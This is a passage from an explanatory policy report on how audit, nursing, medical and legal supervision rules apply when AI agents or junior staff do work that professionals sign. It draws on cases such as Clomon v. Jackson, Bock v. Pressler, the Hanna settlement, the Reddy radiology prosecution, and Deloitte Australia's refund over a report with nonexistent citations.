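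| Form AP, public filing | The firm names the lead partner and other accounting firms that did at least 5% of the audit hours | Nothing about the agent | All of the agent's work |
| QC 1000, quality control | The firm manages risks to the quality of its audits, including risks from technology | Which agents the firm approved and how it tests them | Agents that staff use without approval |

AS 1201 bases the amount of supervision partly on the risk of a serious error and on each team member's knowledge, skill and ability. These factors make sense for an agent too, but if the firm treats the agent as a tool, the manager supervises only the junior auditor, who may know less than anyone else on the team about how the agent can fail.

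AS 1215 is the most useful of the four for exposing hidden AI work. An inspector would probably be suspicious of a file in which a junior compared 20,000 invoices in an afternoon. Even a firm that names only the junior as the performer would have to describe the procedure well enough for an outsider to understand it, which is difficult without mentioning the agent.

The standard has a gap when an agent discards evidence. Auditors must keep any information they have identified that contradicts their final conclusion on a significant issue. If the junior had seen that 20 of the 52 dismissed invoices had no delivery, the audit file would probably have to include those 20. But when the agent dismisses them, it is doubtful that any auditor has "identified" them. The same problem arises under the duty of candour when a law firm's agent drops an unfavourable case. The auditor can close the gap by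 requiring the agent to save all 60 mismatches with its reasons, and then checking a sample of the 52.

Someone should also check the invoices that the agent matched. If it wrongly passed 1% of the remaining 19,940, there would be about 199 bad matches, and a person who rechecked 200 invoices at random would have roughly an 87% chance of finding at least one. Rechecking 200 would take a few hours, compared with weeks for the whole set, and would give the manager some direct evidence about the agent's reliability.

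Investors would learn nothing about any of this from Form AP. Suppose an audit takes 10,000 hours, and an Indian accounting firm works 600 of them. The US firm has to name the Indian firm on the form because that firm did 6% of the work. If an agent takes over those 600 hours, the Indian firm disappears from the form and the agent is not listed in its place. The total also falls to 9,400 hours, so another firm that worked 480 hours rises from 4.8% to 5.1% and now has to be named, although its work has not changed.

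Records are useful only if firms keep them honestly. The audit firm BF Borgers, which a later section covers, falsified its records without AI.

### The delayed rule on quality control

QC 1000 could make firms examine an agent across all their audits. This matters because a faulty agent may repeat the same mistake for every client, while a careless junior affects only a few. The standard had not taken effect by 5 December 2026. When the PCAOB postponed its start date from December 2025 to 15 December 2026, it said older interim standards would stay in force until then.

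On 9 September 2026 the board also loosened the standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the changes on 2 November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. The amendments cut the required retention period for quality control records from seven years to five and let firms assign some quality control roles to people outside the firm (PCAOB, 2026).

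Under another change, a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit has to check others for similar deficiencies only if the first one led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong overall conclusion. If the invoice agent dismissed real mismatches, the firm would probably have to check other audits that used it. If a file merely credited a junior with the agent's work, and the evidence was otherwise sound, the firm might not have to check any others. Hidden AI work could then continue in other files until it caused a more serious problem.

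The board's changes were meant to reduce costs and align its rules with other standards without weakening investor protection. Smaller firms can fairly argue that elaborate quality systems cost more than they are worth. That argument is less persuasive for AI agents, because a firm can often search its own systems for every audit that used a particular agent.

### What UK audit firms measured

The UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, studied how the country's six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools, including some that use AI. It reported on 26 June 2025 that the firms had processes to certify tools before use but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. It also published guidance that day on using AI in audits and documenting that use.

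Certification shows that a tool worked on the cases it was tested on, but not whether auditors who use it for a year find more errors in company accounts or stop looking carefully because it seems reliable. Firms have a reasonable excuse for not measuring these effects, since nobody knows how many errors a real set of accounts contains. They could still add known errors to test files, or have people repeat a sample of the tool's work and compare the results.

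The UK findings are almost eighteen months old and cover automated tools generally, so they may not reflect how these firms monitor agents now. But they give reason to doubt that large firms with money and experienced inspectors were already measuring how AI affected their work.

### Deloitte Australia's refund

Much of large accounting firms' business is consulting, which these audit and tax standards do not cover. In 2025 the Australian government published a report that Deloitte had written for its employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report reviewed an automated system for penalising welfare recipients who failed to meet their obligations.

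Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the department published Deloitte's corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

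The tool ran on the department's own systems and under its licence, so no confidential information went to an outside provider. Even a rule like the AICPA's 1.150.040 would therefore probably not have required Deloitte to disclose the tool's use. A record of who had checked each reference, like the one auditors must keep for their procedures, would have been more useful because it would have shown the partner in charge that nobody had opened the missing works.

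Deloitte and the department said the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, since a recommendation can be sound even if a footnote is wrong. But readers of the original version could not tell which findings rested on sources that someone at Deloitte had read, and the department learned of the problem only after an outside academic checked the report.

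## What do medical and nursing delegation standards require?

The rules mostly let lawyers and accountants decide how closely to supervise. American medicine has some more specific standards. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some people with disabilities, sets levels of supervision as a condition of payment. Nursing bodies have a checklist for delegating care. Courts have ruled on surgeons who let a colleague operate in their place, and some states require clinicians to tell patients about AI.

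In a hypothetical case, a woman who started a new blood-pressure drug a month ago messages her clinic to say that her left ankle has swollen. An AI agent reads the message and her record, then drafts a reply in her doctor's name, telling her that swelling is a common side effect and that she should rest with her legs raised and mention it at her next appointment. This advice would be reasonable for most people who take the drug, but the drug usually makes both ankles swell, and swelling in one leg can be a sign of a blood clot. A nurse reads the draft, finds it sensible and sends it.

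### Medicare's three levels of supervision

Medicare's levels depend mainly on where the physician is. Derricks and Cogley (2003), in *General, Direct and Personal Supervision*, summarise them:

- Under general supervision, the physician directs the service overall but can be elsewhere.
- Under direct supervision, the physician is in the office suite and immediately available.
- Under personal supervision, the physician is in the room during the procedure.

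These levels matter for "incident to" billing, which lets a physician bill Medicare for services that nurses, medical assistants or other staff provide as part of the physician's treatment. Staff must follow a plan of care set by the billing practitioner, according to the National Law Review. Direct supervision is the default, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allows general supervision for behavioural health and some care management services.

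Medicare now lets a supervising physician be "immediately available" by live video instead of being nearby. It first allowed this during the COVID-19 pandemic and made it permanent on 1 January 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Virtual direct supervision allowed for incident to Medicare billing* (2026). A phone call without video does not count, and physicians cannot supervise by video for surgery where Medicare's payment also covers 10 or 90 days of follow-up care. The law firm Venable (2026) says the supervisor must be able to see and hear the service in real time and intervene at once.

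Medicare therefore requires that staff be able to reach a supervisor while the work is going on, which professional ethics rules generally do not. The associate in the overnight motion example did not break an ethics rule just by going home while the agent worked. But if a nurse gives an injection that needs direct supervision and no physician is available, the practice cannot bill it as "incident to".

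But the payment rules require much less regarding the quality of supervision. A physician can meet the requirement by being available by video all afternoon without ever looking at the nurse's work, and the supervisor need not be the treating doctor. Medicare uses the rule to decide whether to pay, while a medical board would want to know whether the care was competent.

The levels also fit AI agents badly. *Services and supplies incident to a physician's professional services* (2010) defines the staff whose work a physician can bill this way as "any individual" acting under supervision, which suggests a person. If a nurse uses an agent, the physician supervises the nurse, and the billing rule does not require the physician to know about the agent. Live supervision depends on work happening at human speed. A physician on a video link can interrupt a nurse who is dressing a wound incorrectly,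 but an agent could draft 200 replies before the physician had read the first.

The supervision levels for diagnostic tests apply only to carrying out the test. A physician must always interpret the results, according to Radiology Today. This keeps a doctor responsible for reading a scan but leaves open how much of the reading the doctor may take from an AI system.

### The five rights of nursing delegation

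Nurses have a more practical standard. The *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), from the American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), set out "five rights" that apply when a nurse gives a task to another nurse or to an assistant. The guidelines apply where a state's nursing law does not address the matter. The last column of the table applies the five rights to the agent that drafts replies, which is an inference because the guidelines do not mention AI.

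| Right | What the guidelines require | An agent that drafts replies |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The task is in the delegate's job description or the workplace's written policies | The clinic can write a policy that allows drafts about appointments and excludes new symptoms |
| Circumstance | The patient's condition is stable, and the delegate reports any change | A newly swollen ankle is a change, so the agent should pass the message to a nurse |
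| Person | The delegate has the skills and knowledge for the task | The clinic can test the agent, but the agent has no training record or licence |
| Directions and communication | The nurse gives specific instructions, and the delegate understands them and agrees to the task | The agent can follow instructions, but its "agreement" commits nobody |
| Supervision and evaluation | The nurse monitors the work, follows up and evaluates how the patient does | A nurse can check the draft before sending it, and staff can follow up with the patient |

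The first two rights apply fairly well to AI because they concern the task and the patient. A clinic that had followed them would have caught the problem with the ankle, because it would have set the agent to send messages about new symptoms to a nurse without drafting any advice.

The other three depend, to varying degrees, on the delegate being a person. Under the guidelines, delegates must turn down tasks they don't feel competent to do. A new assistant might tell the nurse that she has never dealt with a particular drug. But an agent may draft an answer about a blood clot as fluently as one about parking, unless the clinic has built and tested a way for it to stop.

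The guidelines' requirements for employers are easier to adapt to AI agents. Employers must check each delegate's competence, keep the results on file and repeat the check periodically. A clinic could test the agent on 500 old messages, including 50 that mention a warning sign, and count how many of those 50 it missed.

The rules on accountability are harder to apply to AI agents. The nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient, but the delegate is "fully responsible" for the delegated task. An agent cannot take on that responsibility, so it has to fall to the nurse, the clinic or the vendor, and the guidelines do not specify which.

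The guidelines also forbid nurses to delegate clinical reasoning or nursing judgement. Deciding that a swollen ankle is probably a side effect takes clinical reasoning. If the agent counts as a delegate, the nurse should not have let it draft that advice, however carefully she read the draft afterwards. She could reply that the agent is a tool, like a drug reference book, and that she exercised her own judgement when she approved the text. As with California's ban on lawyers delegating to AI, whether that argument holds depends on whether she thought about the ankle or only about whether the reply read well.

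Under the guidelines, delegation is at the nurse's discretion, and a nurse who thinks it unsuitable should do the task herself. If a hospital turns on automatic drafting for everyone, she may not have delegated anything, because the draft is there when she opens the message. She can delete it, but by then she has read one explanation for the patient's swelling before forming her own. A later section covers experiments on whether doctors catch errors in such drafts.

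### The surgeon who was not there

In May 1977 Thomas Perna entered a New Jersey hospital and agreed to have kidney stones removed. His consent form named Dr Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, as the surgeon. Two other doctors from Pirozzi's group operated while he was off duty. The group usually chose the surgeon just before an operation and did not tell patients. Perna learned who had operated only when complications sent him back to the hospital in June.

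In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a patient in this position could sue the operating surgeons for battery (touching someone without consent), even if they had operated skilfully and the patient had benefited. The claim against Pirozzi was for malpractice, because he had agreed to operate and owed his patient a duty of trust. The court ordered a new trial, so it did not decide whether any of the doctors were liable.

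The two substitutes did not know that only Pirozzi's name was on the form. The group's normal way of assigning work was enough to mislead the patient, even without a plan to deceive. The same can happen if a hospital adds AI drafting to its software and patients keep receiving messages under their doctors' names.

The court relied partly on a 1982 opinion of the American Medical Association (AMA), which called operating on another doctor's patient without the patient's knowledge and consent "a deceit". The AMA also considered it "ghost surgery" if the named surgeon only assisted a trainee and the patient did not know who was operating. The AMA's current opinion, *Substitution of Surgeon*, is milder and says that a hidden substitution "risks compromising" trust. But it still requires the surgeon to obtain informed consent and to tell the patient that others will take part and whether the surgeon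 will personally supervise them.

The rule has limits. In *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich*, a later New Jersey case, the chosen surgeon performed a spinal fusion, but the vascular surgeon who assisted him was not the one the patient expected. The patient had no proof that the change caused an injury, and the trial judge rejected his claims for battery, breach of contract and breach of the duty of trust.

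### Does the rule cover AI?

Battery requires touching, so it does not cover an AI system that only writes text. The patient would need another claim, such as malpractice or lack of informed consent. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) explains that a patient suing over informed consent usually has to show that an undisclosed risk caused harm, and that the patient or a prudent person would have decided differently if told of it. Some states also limit the duty to obtain informed consent to surgery and other invasive procedures, which would exclude the ankle reply.

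AI transcription is the weakest case for applying *Perna*. When a system writes up the notes of a consultation, the patient may object to being recorded, and an error in the notes can be dangerous, but the patient still sees the doctor they chose.

Whether a doctor must tell a patient about an AI's treatment recommendation depends on how the doctor uses it. Cohen points out that doctors also draw on journal articles, lectures and past patients, and no court expects them to list all of these. An AI recommendation that a doctor weighs along with everything else looks similar. But Cohen also thinks a patient could have a claim if they went to a famous diagnostician and unknowingly received a junior colleague's diagnosis. He thinks AI use resembles this case more closely the more automatically the doctor adopts the system's advice.

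In *Hurley v. Kirk*, a 2017 case that Cohen discusses, Oklahoma's Supreme Court required a physician to get the patient's consent before letting a non-doctor perform significant parts of an operation that the physician had agreed to perform. Cohen still tentatively concludes that doctors who do not mention AI will usually not violate informed consent law. He thinks a patient has a stronger claim if they ask about AI and the doctor falsely denies using it.

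Drafted messages can fall at either end of Cohen's range. The nurse approved the draft because it sounded sensible, so the agent made most of the clinical decision and the doctor whose name was on the message made none of it. If she had opened the patient's record, noticed that only one ankle was swollen and rewritten the reply, the draft would have been one input among several. The patient can't tell which happened because the message looks similar either way.

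### California drops the notice after a review

California's Assembly Bill 3030 (AB 3030) has applied since January 2025. It covers health facilities, clinics and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health (AGORA, *California Assembly Bill 3030*, 2024). Each message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The AI notice must appear prominently at the start of a letter or email and stay visible throughout an online chat. Messages about appointments or bills do not need a notice.

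None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. An earlier version of the bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3030*, was aimed at AI that generates "responses for health care providers to communicate with patients", which fits the ankle draft. The legislature later added the exemption, as the Medical Board of California (2024) reported to its members that August. Because the nurse read the ankle reply, the clinic did not have to tell the patient that AI wrote it.

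There is a sensible argument for the exemption. Clinics have long sent patients standard letters that someone else wrote, and patients may not need a warning about text that a nurse has checked. If clinics dislike putting AI notices on their messages, the exemption also gives them a reason to have a person read each message.

A clinic can get AB 3030's exemption after very little reading. The law does not define "reviewed" or require the reviewer to open the patient's record, correct anything or keep evidence of the check. If a nurse has 80 drafts to clear and spends two minutes on each, enough for a look at the record, the work takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. At 15 seconds each, it takes 20 minutes. The clinic would claim the exemption in both cases, and the patient could not tell from the message how long the nurse had spent on it.

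The reviewer does not have to know the patient either. The definition covers anyone licensed or certified under the part of California law that governs the health professions, so a physical therapist could apparently review the reply about the ankle. Because a reviewed message carries no notice, the patient does not get the warning that might have led her to ask whether a doctor saw that it was only her left ankle.

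The Medical Board of California and the Osteopathic Medical Board of California could investigate a careless review, since they have jurisdiction over physicians who violate the law. In 2024 the boards expected to start taking complaints through their websites, according to Morgan Lewis' *California law requiring disclaimers by healthcare providers using GenAI will affect providers* (2024). But patients who never learn that AI was involved are unlikely to complain about it.

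California could keep the incentive to review and remove most of this problem by requiring a shorter notice on reviewed messages instead of none. A reviewed message could end with "AI drafted this reply, and a nurse checked it against your record." That would be close to what the AMA expects of surgeons, who must tell patients how closely they will supervise their substitutes. It would also make a false statement easier to prove, because the clinic would have claimed a specific check. A later section covers how patients react to such statements. AB 3030 was still in force as of August 2026, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' analysis of another bill (2026).

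### Texas requires both, and Illinois bans some uses

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record. Practitioners must review all records created with AI to the Texas Medical Board's standards. They must also tell their patients that they use AI, even if they have reviewed its output.

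The ankle draft probably falls under this law because it used the patient's record to suggest a cause and what to do about it. But SB 1188 does not specify when or how to tell patients. A clinic might argue that one line on a registration form is enough, although a patient who read it in January would not know that AI drafted a particular reply in June. The law probably would not cover AI that only drafts a reminder to fast before a blood test.

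The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 for knowingly using protected health information for financial gain. Licensing agencies can suspend or revoke a licence only after three or more violations. A second law, House Bill 149, took effect on 1 January 2026 and also requires providers to disclose AI use, according to the Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*.

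Illinois went further in August 2025, but only for therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication. AI may suggest a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Before using AI to help with a session that is recorded or transcribed, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

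Suppose a client writes to her therapist at night that she can't stop panicking, and an AI agent drafts a comforting reply for the therapist to approve in the morning. The agent has not interacted directly with the client. But the act permits AI only for administrative and supplementary support, neither of which includes therapeutic communication, and offering emotional support counts as therapeutic communication. On that reading, the therapist's review would not make the draft lawful. The therapist would have to write the reply, which takes more time but at least ensures that the therapist has thought about the client.

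The definition of "licensed professional" includes psychiatric nurses but not physicians, so a psychiatric nurse has to follow these limits on using AI, while a psychiatrist in the same clinic apparently does not.

### Who answers when the AI is wrong

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline American doctors. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it says that the physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and that boards should hold the physician accountable for any harm. This guidance does not bind the boards.

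The FSMB policy is stricter than the disclosure laws in some ways. Doctors should be able to give a medical reason for following an AI recommendation, and should record why if they reject one. Simply carrying out the advice may fall below the standard of care, "no matter how positive the outcome may be". If the system is too complex to explain step by step, the doctor still needs a reasonable account of how it reached its answer and why following it was appropriate. Doctors should also review records that AI created, tell patients when and how they use AI, and get consent before applying it to a patient's care. The policy makes no exception for reviewed messages, so a clinic can comply with AB 3030 and still fall short of the policy.

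The duty to give a reason is the most useful of these for ensuring that supervision actually happens. Under it, someone would have had to explain why they considered the woman's swelling a side effect. That the drug often causes swelling is not a good explanation when only one ankle has swollen.

The FSMB's policy is also broader than the lawyers' rules, under which a supervisor is not automatically responsible for a paralegal's misconduct. It covers "any harms that occur", although it adds that the degree of accountability should depend on the risk and on how closely the AI's task resembles the practice of medicine.

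Doctors can fairly object that this makes them answer for systems they did not choose and cannot inspect. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus*, the FSMB's guidance holds doctors responsible even if a hospital or other employer supplies the AI. The hospital may have selected the agent, set the number of messages per shift and accepted an update that made the drafts worse, all without giving the doctor a say.

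On 29 October 2026, the AMA released a framework that would divide responsibility for AI decisions and failures among the parties involved (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Earlier that month, the AMA said in guidance on AI agents that agents should gain clinical authority only through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*).

The FSMB has a practical reason to concentrate on doctors, because state medical boards regulate licensed people and have no direct power over software or the companies that sell it. If a board excused every doctor who blamed the hospital's system, it might have nobody left to discipline. Doctors also have real control over the messages they approve, since they can refuse to send them.

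Both sides have a point, and which is stronger depends on the error. The patient wrote that her left ankle was swollen, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake, and it is reasonable to hold the reviewer responsible. If the agent's summary of her record had left out a recent operation, which raises the risk of a clot, a reviewer told to rely on the summary would have had little chance of noticing. The hospital and the vendor should answer for most of that failure. If the hospital allowed only 15 seconds per message, it should also share the blame for the first error. The FSMB's policy asks hospitals to give doctors training and performance reports on their AI tools, but a medical board cannot discipline a hospital for failing to do so.

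The FSMB's position is harder to apply when no doctor reviews the individual case. Utah is already testing AI in prescribing, in a pilot covered in a later section. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has drafted a model law that would license companies to provide care through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe without a human supervising each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that earlier versions were introduced in Idaho and Iowa this year and did not pass. Under the latest version, if the state did not decide within 90 days, a company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement.

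A licence would at least let the state hold a company accountable and revoke the licence if necessary, but an automatic licence would let the company treat patients before any regulator had checked its evidence. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* sets out the policy it has adopted that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The FSMB has formed a group to draft model guidelines for state boards, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no direct supervision by a physician. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, the group's remit includes when to tell patients about AI and what oversight to expect from the practitioners who use it.

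## What happened when professionals signed work they had not reviewed?

Professionals who sign work without reviewing it are hard to hold to account, because a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read anything. Long before AI agents, lawyers, doctors and auditors were signing work done by software and less qualified staff, sometimes hundreds of items a day. The older cases show what proof a court or regulator needs that nobody reviewed the work. A later section covers the cases about AI.

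### What a lawyer's signature implies

The most developed law on this question comes from debt collection. In 1991 Christ Clomon received a series of letters about $9.42 she allegedly owed for magazines. Five carried the letterhead and signature of Philip Jackson, a lawyer who worked part-time for the collection agency. Jackson had approved the standard wording and the procedure for sending the letters, but he never saw her letters or looked at her file. A computer reproduced his signature. The agency sent collection letters for the same magazine company to about a million people a year.

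Clomon sued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that forbids debt collectors to mislead debtors. Jackson argued that the letters were accurate because he was a lawyer and they came from him. The appeals court disagreed, and Cabranes (1993) wrote in *Christ Clomon v. Philip D. Jackson* that a lawyer's signature on a collection letter implies that the lawyer controlled or supervised sending it and formed an opinion about that debtor's case. Jackson had done neither for Clomon. She won $1,000, the most the law allows on top of actual losses, plus her legal costs.

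Jackson also argued that collectors cannot afford to have a lawyer consider every small debt. The court accepted that mass mailing may sometimes be the only practical way to reach so many people. But the agency could have sent the same letters in its own name, as it did with the first letter Clomon received.

Courts now call this requirement "meaningful attorney involvement". A debt collector misleads a debtor by sending a document in a lawyer's name if no lawyer exercised professional judgement about the case. The debtor can win even if they owe the full amount, because the false statement is about who did the work.

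### Four seconds for a lawsuit

Jackson had not looked at anything. Deciding how much review is enough is harder, and the best-known case on this question concerns Pressler and Pressler, a New Jersey collection firm. In October 2011, the firm sued Daniel Bock for about $8,100 in credit card debt on behalf of a company that had bought the debt.

Software and non-lawyers did most of the work. They checked Bock's details in several rounds for missing information, bankruptcy, a bad address and an expired time limit for suing. Staff then filled in a standard complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and put it in a queue for Ralph Gulko, the only lawyer involved. Gulko had the complaint on one screen and a summary of the data on another. If the two matched and nobody had flagged a problem, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature and sent the complaint for filing.

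According to the firm's computer records, Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day and rejected ten of them. At four seconds each, 673 reviews would take about 45 minutes.

Bock sued the firm, and a federal judge ruled for him. A signed complaint misleads the debtor, held McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, unless the lawyer has done two things by the time of signing:

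- drafted the complaint or reviewed it carefully; and
- made a reasonable inquiry, sufficient for a good-faith belief that the facts and the law support it.

Gulko had done neither. Nobody at the firm had read Bock's card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to the firm's client, although the complaint began by stating that the client owned the account.

The firm argued that debt cases are simple, that its forms and computers were good enough for them, and that nothing in the complaint was untrue. These arguments have some merit, since a computer that checks every file for bankruptcy may well be more reliable than a lawyer on the six-hundredth file of the day, and Bock himself settled the debt case for $3,000. The judge did not object to the automation, but he held that the complaint was misleading even if everything in it was true, because it implied that a lawyer had looked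 into the case.

Courts had already rejected reviews that were only slightly better than none. In *Nielson v. Dickerson* (2002), a lawyer had glanced at nearly every printout for perhaps a few seconds, looking for errors in the creditor's data. The court called that review "ministerial", meaning a clerk could have done it. In *Miller v. Upton, Cohen & Slamowitz* (2009), a judge held that a review by someone else, even another lawyer on the same side, could not replace the signing lawyer's own.

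McNulty said that four seconds might have counted for less if Gulko had learned the contents of the card agreement and the transfer document indirectly. That could matter for AI agents. An agent could read both documents and give the lawyer a half-page summary that quotes the relevant clauses. A lawyer who read it would know much more about the case than Gulko did, but a court would still have to decide whether it was reasonable to trust the summary.

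The overnight motion would probably pass the first half of McNulty's test, because the partner read it, but fail the second, because nobody had checked whether the law supported it. The comparison is only an analogy, since the doctrine protects consumers from debt collectors and does not apply to an ordinary contract dispute.

The firm appealed Bock's victory, and two federal agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), supported him. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) quotes their argument that four seconds was not enough "under any conceivable standard". In July 2016 the appeals court set the ruling aside on a different ground, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. The Supreme Court had just clarified what kind of injury a person must suffer to sue in federal court,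 and the lower court had to consider whether Bock had suffered one. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Court Finds Lack of Attorney Meaningful Involvement Sufficient for Article III Standing* (2017) reported that the lower court decided in 2017 that the lack of a real review was itself a sufficient injury, and upheld the judgment in his favour.

### What the Hanna firm had to change

Bock's case concerned one complaint, but the CFPB used the same doctrine against a whole firm, Frederick J. Hanna & Associates. The firm had filed more than 350,000 debt lawsuits in Georgia between 2009 and 2013, with 8 to 16 lawyers at a time and hundreds of other staff. According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2014), one lawyer signed about 138,000 of these lawsuits in two years, or roughly 1,300 a week. Support staff chose whom to sue, calculated what each person owed and drafted the complaints. The firm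 expected its lawyers to spend no more than a minute on each complaint, and they checked mainly grammar and spelling.

At a minute each, a person could have reviewed 1,300 lawsuits in about 22 hours, well within an ordinary working week. The volume alone did not prove that the lawyer had skipped the reviews. The CFPB had a stronger argument about what the lawyers looked at, because checking spelling cannot establish whether a debt is real.

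The CFPB also noted that the firm dropped more than 40,000 of the lawsuits after serving them, and that people who hired a lawyer were almost four times as likely to have their cases dismissed. The CFPB believed that the firm often dropped cases because it could not prove its claims. That inference is reasonable, but a collector might also drop a valid claim when someone contests it, because litigating would cost more than the debt was worth.

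Frederick J. Hanna & Associates strongly denied the allegations, according to Fox Business' *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sues debt collection firm for mass-produced law suits*. In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Supporting Memorandum of Law* (2014), the firm also objected to the CFPB's involvement, arguing that states had always regulated lawyers and that its own lawyers already answered to the state bar and the courts. The judge rejected the motion in July 2015, and the two sides settled. The firm and its three main partners agreed to pay $3.1 million without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided how much its lawyers had reviewed.

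The settlement is still valuable because it turns "meaningful involvement" into specific steps. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2016), the lawyer named on a new lawsuit must first:

- log in to the consumer's file, using software that records the access;
- review original documents that show the person's name, part of the account number and the amount claimed, as well as the contract terms if the claim depends on them;
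- confirm that the time limit has not run out, that bankruptcy does not block the claim, and that the person's identity and address are correct; and
- certify that the lawsuit complies with the order.

The lawyer has to look at the documents personally for the second step, but for the third may rely on "methods or means proven to be historically reliable and accurate". An automated bankruptcy search with a good track record would presumably qualify. This is also a sensible way to divide work with an AI agent, because a firm can test a bankruptcy search's yes or no answers on thousands of old files, while a fault in the evidence for a particular debt may appear only in that person's documents.

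The order's obvious weakness is that a lawyer could open the file, ignore it and click to certify. But the lawyer would be making a specific false statement, and the firm would have a record of how many files the lawyer opened that day.

### When the access logs are wrong

Gulko accepted the computer logs in Bock's case, which settled the facts. In the prosecution of Rajashakher Reddy, an Atlanta radiologist, the two sides disputed the logs.

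Reddy's company interpreted X-rays and other scans remotely for hospitals that lacked full-time radiologists. Technicians looked at the images first and drafted reports, but were not qualified to make the final assessment. Prosecutors said Reddy signed thousands of these drafts without looking at the images, or had employees sign with his password. Between May 2007 and January 2008 he signed more than 70,000 reports, nearly 300 a day. The logs recorded him opening an image fewer than 5,900 times. Dozens of the signatures were made while he was on planes without internet access, according to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011).

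Company representatives called this an administrative issue that had not affected patient care, Becker's Spine Review reported in *Georgia Radiologist Arraigned on Fraud Charges*. A jury convicted Reddy of fraud and obstruction in July 2011. That December the judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to repay $919,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

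An appeals court threw out all the convictions in August 2013 and sent the case back for a new trial. The opinion, by Voorhees (2013), in *United States of America v. Rajashakher P. Reddy*, describes several problems with the logs:

- They covered only images opened through the company's main server in Atlanta. Reddy said he had spent much of his time at a hospital with its own server.
- Another radiologist who had worked at that hospital had only 64 logged views, against about 7,077 reports.
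- On 4 July 2007 the logs gave Reddy 26 views against 253 reports. A technician called the first number "ridiculous", because Reddy had been giving him detailed feedback on reports all day.
- The company's own IT director described the logs as "junk".

The appeals court overturned the convictions for another reason. The trial judge had refused to let the jury hear from Benjamin Sacks, a radiologist who had re-examined 1,060 of the company's images for the defence and agreed with Reddy's reports on 1,053 of them. The appeals court thought a jury could infer from that level of agreement that a radiologist had probably read the images. Prosecutors had no evidence that a misread image had harmed any patient.

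Accurate reports are weaker evidence that a doctor reviewed them than they seem, because experienced technicians could also be right about most scans if most were simple. The government said that Reddy's work was simpler than his colleagues', and that Sacks had partly chosen which images to review. With AI, accuracy would be almost no evidence of review. If an AI system agreed with radiologists 99% of the time, a doctor could sign its reports unread and a later reviewer would find almost nothing wrong with them. The better the system, the harder it is to tell from the work whether a professional checked it, which makes reliable logs more important.

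Prosecutors had also accused Reddy of telling employees to destroy the access logs and produce false ones. The appeals court vacated his conviction on that charge along with the others. The Composite State Board of Medical Examiners' *November 2014 Public Board Actions List* (2014) contains a reinstatement order for a Georgia physician named Rajashaker P. Reddy, apparently the same man.

### Denials in batches and copied audit files

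Doctors also sign decisions for insurers. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to flag claims for tests and treatments that it did not cover for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors could then reject the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

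That figure is an average over whole batches, so it does not measure how long a doctor spent on any one claim, but it leaves almost no time for medical judgement. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system helped pay doctors faster for common, fairly cheap procedures and denied nobody care, because the review came after treatment. The last point is true, but a patient whose claim the insurer rejects may have to pay the bill.

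Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, arguing among other things that their insurance plans required a doctor to decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. Their argument resembles Clomon's because they say a computer made decisions that they were entitled to have a professional make.

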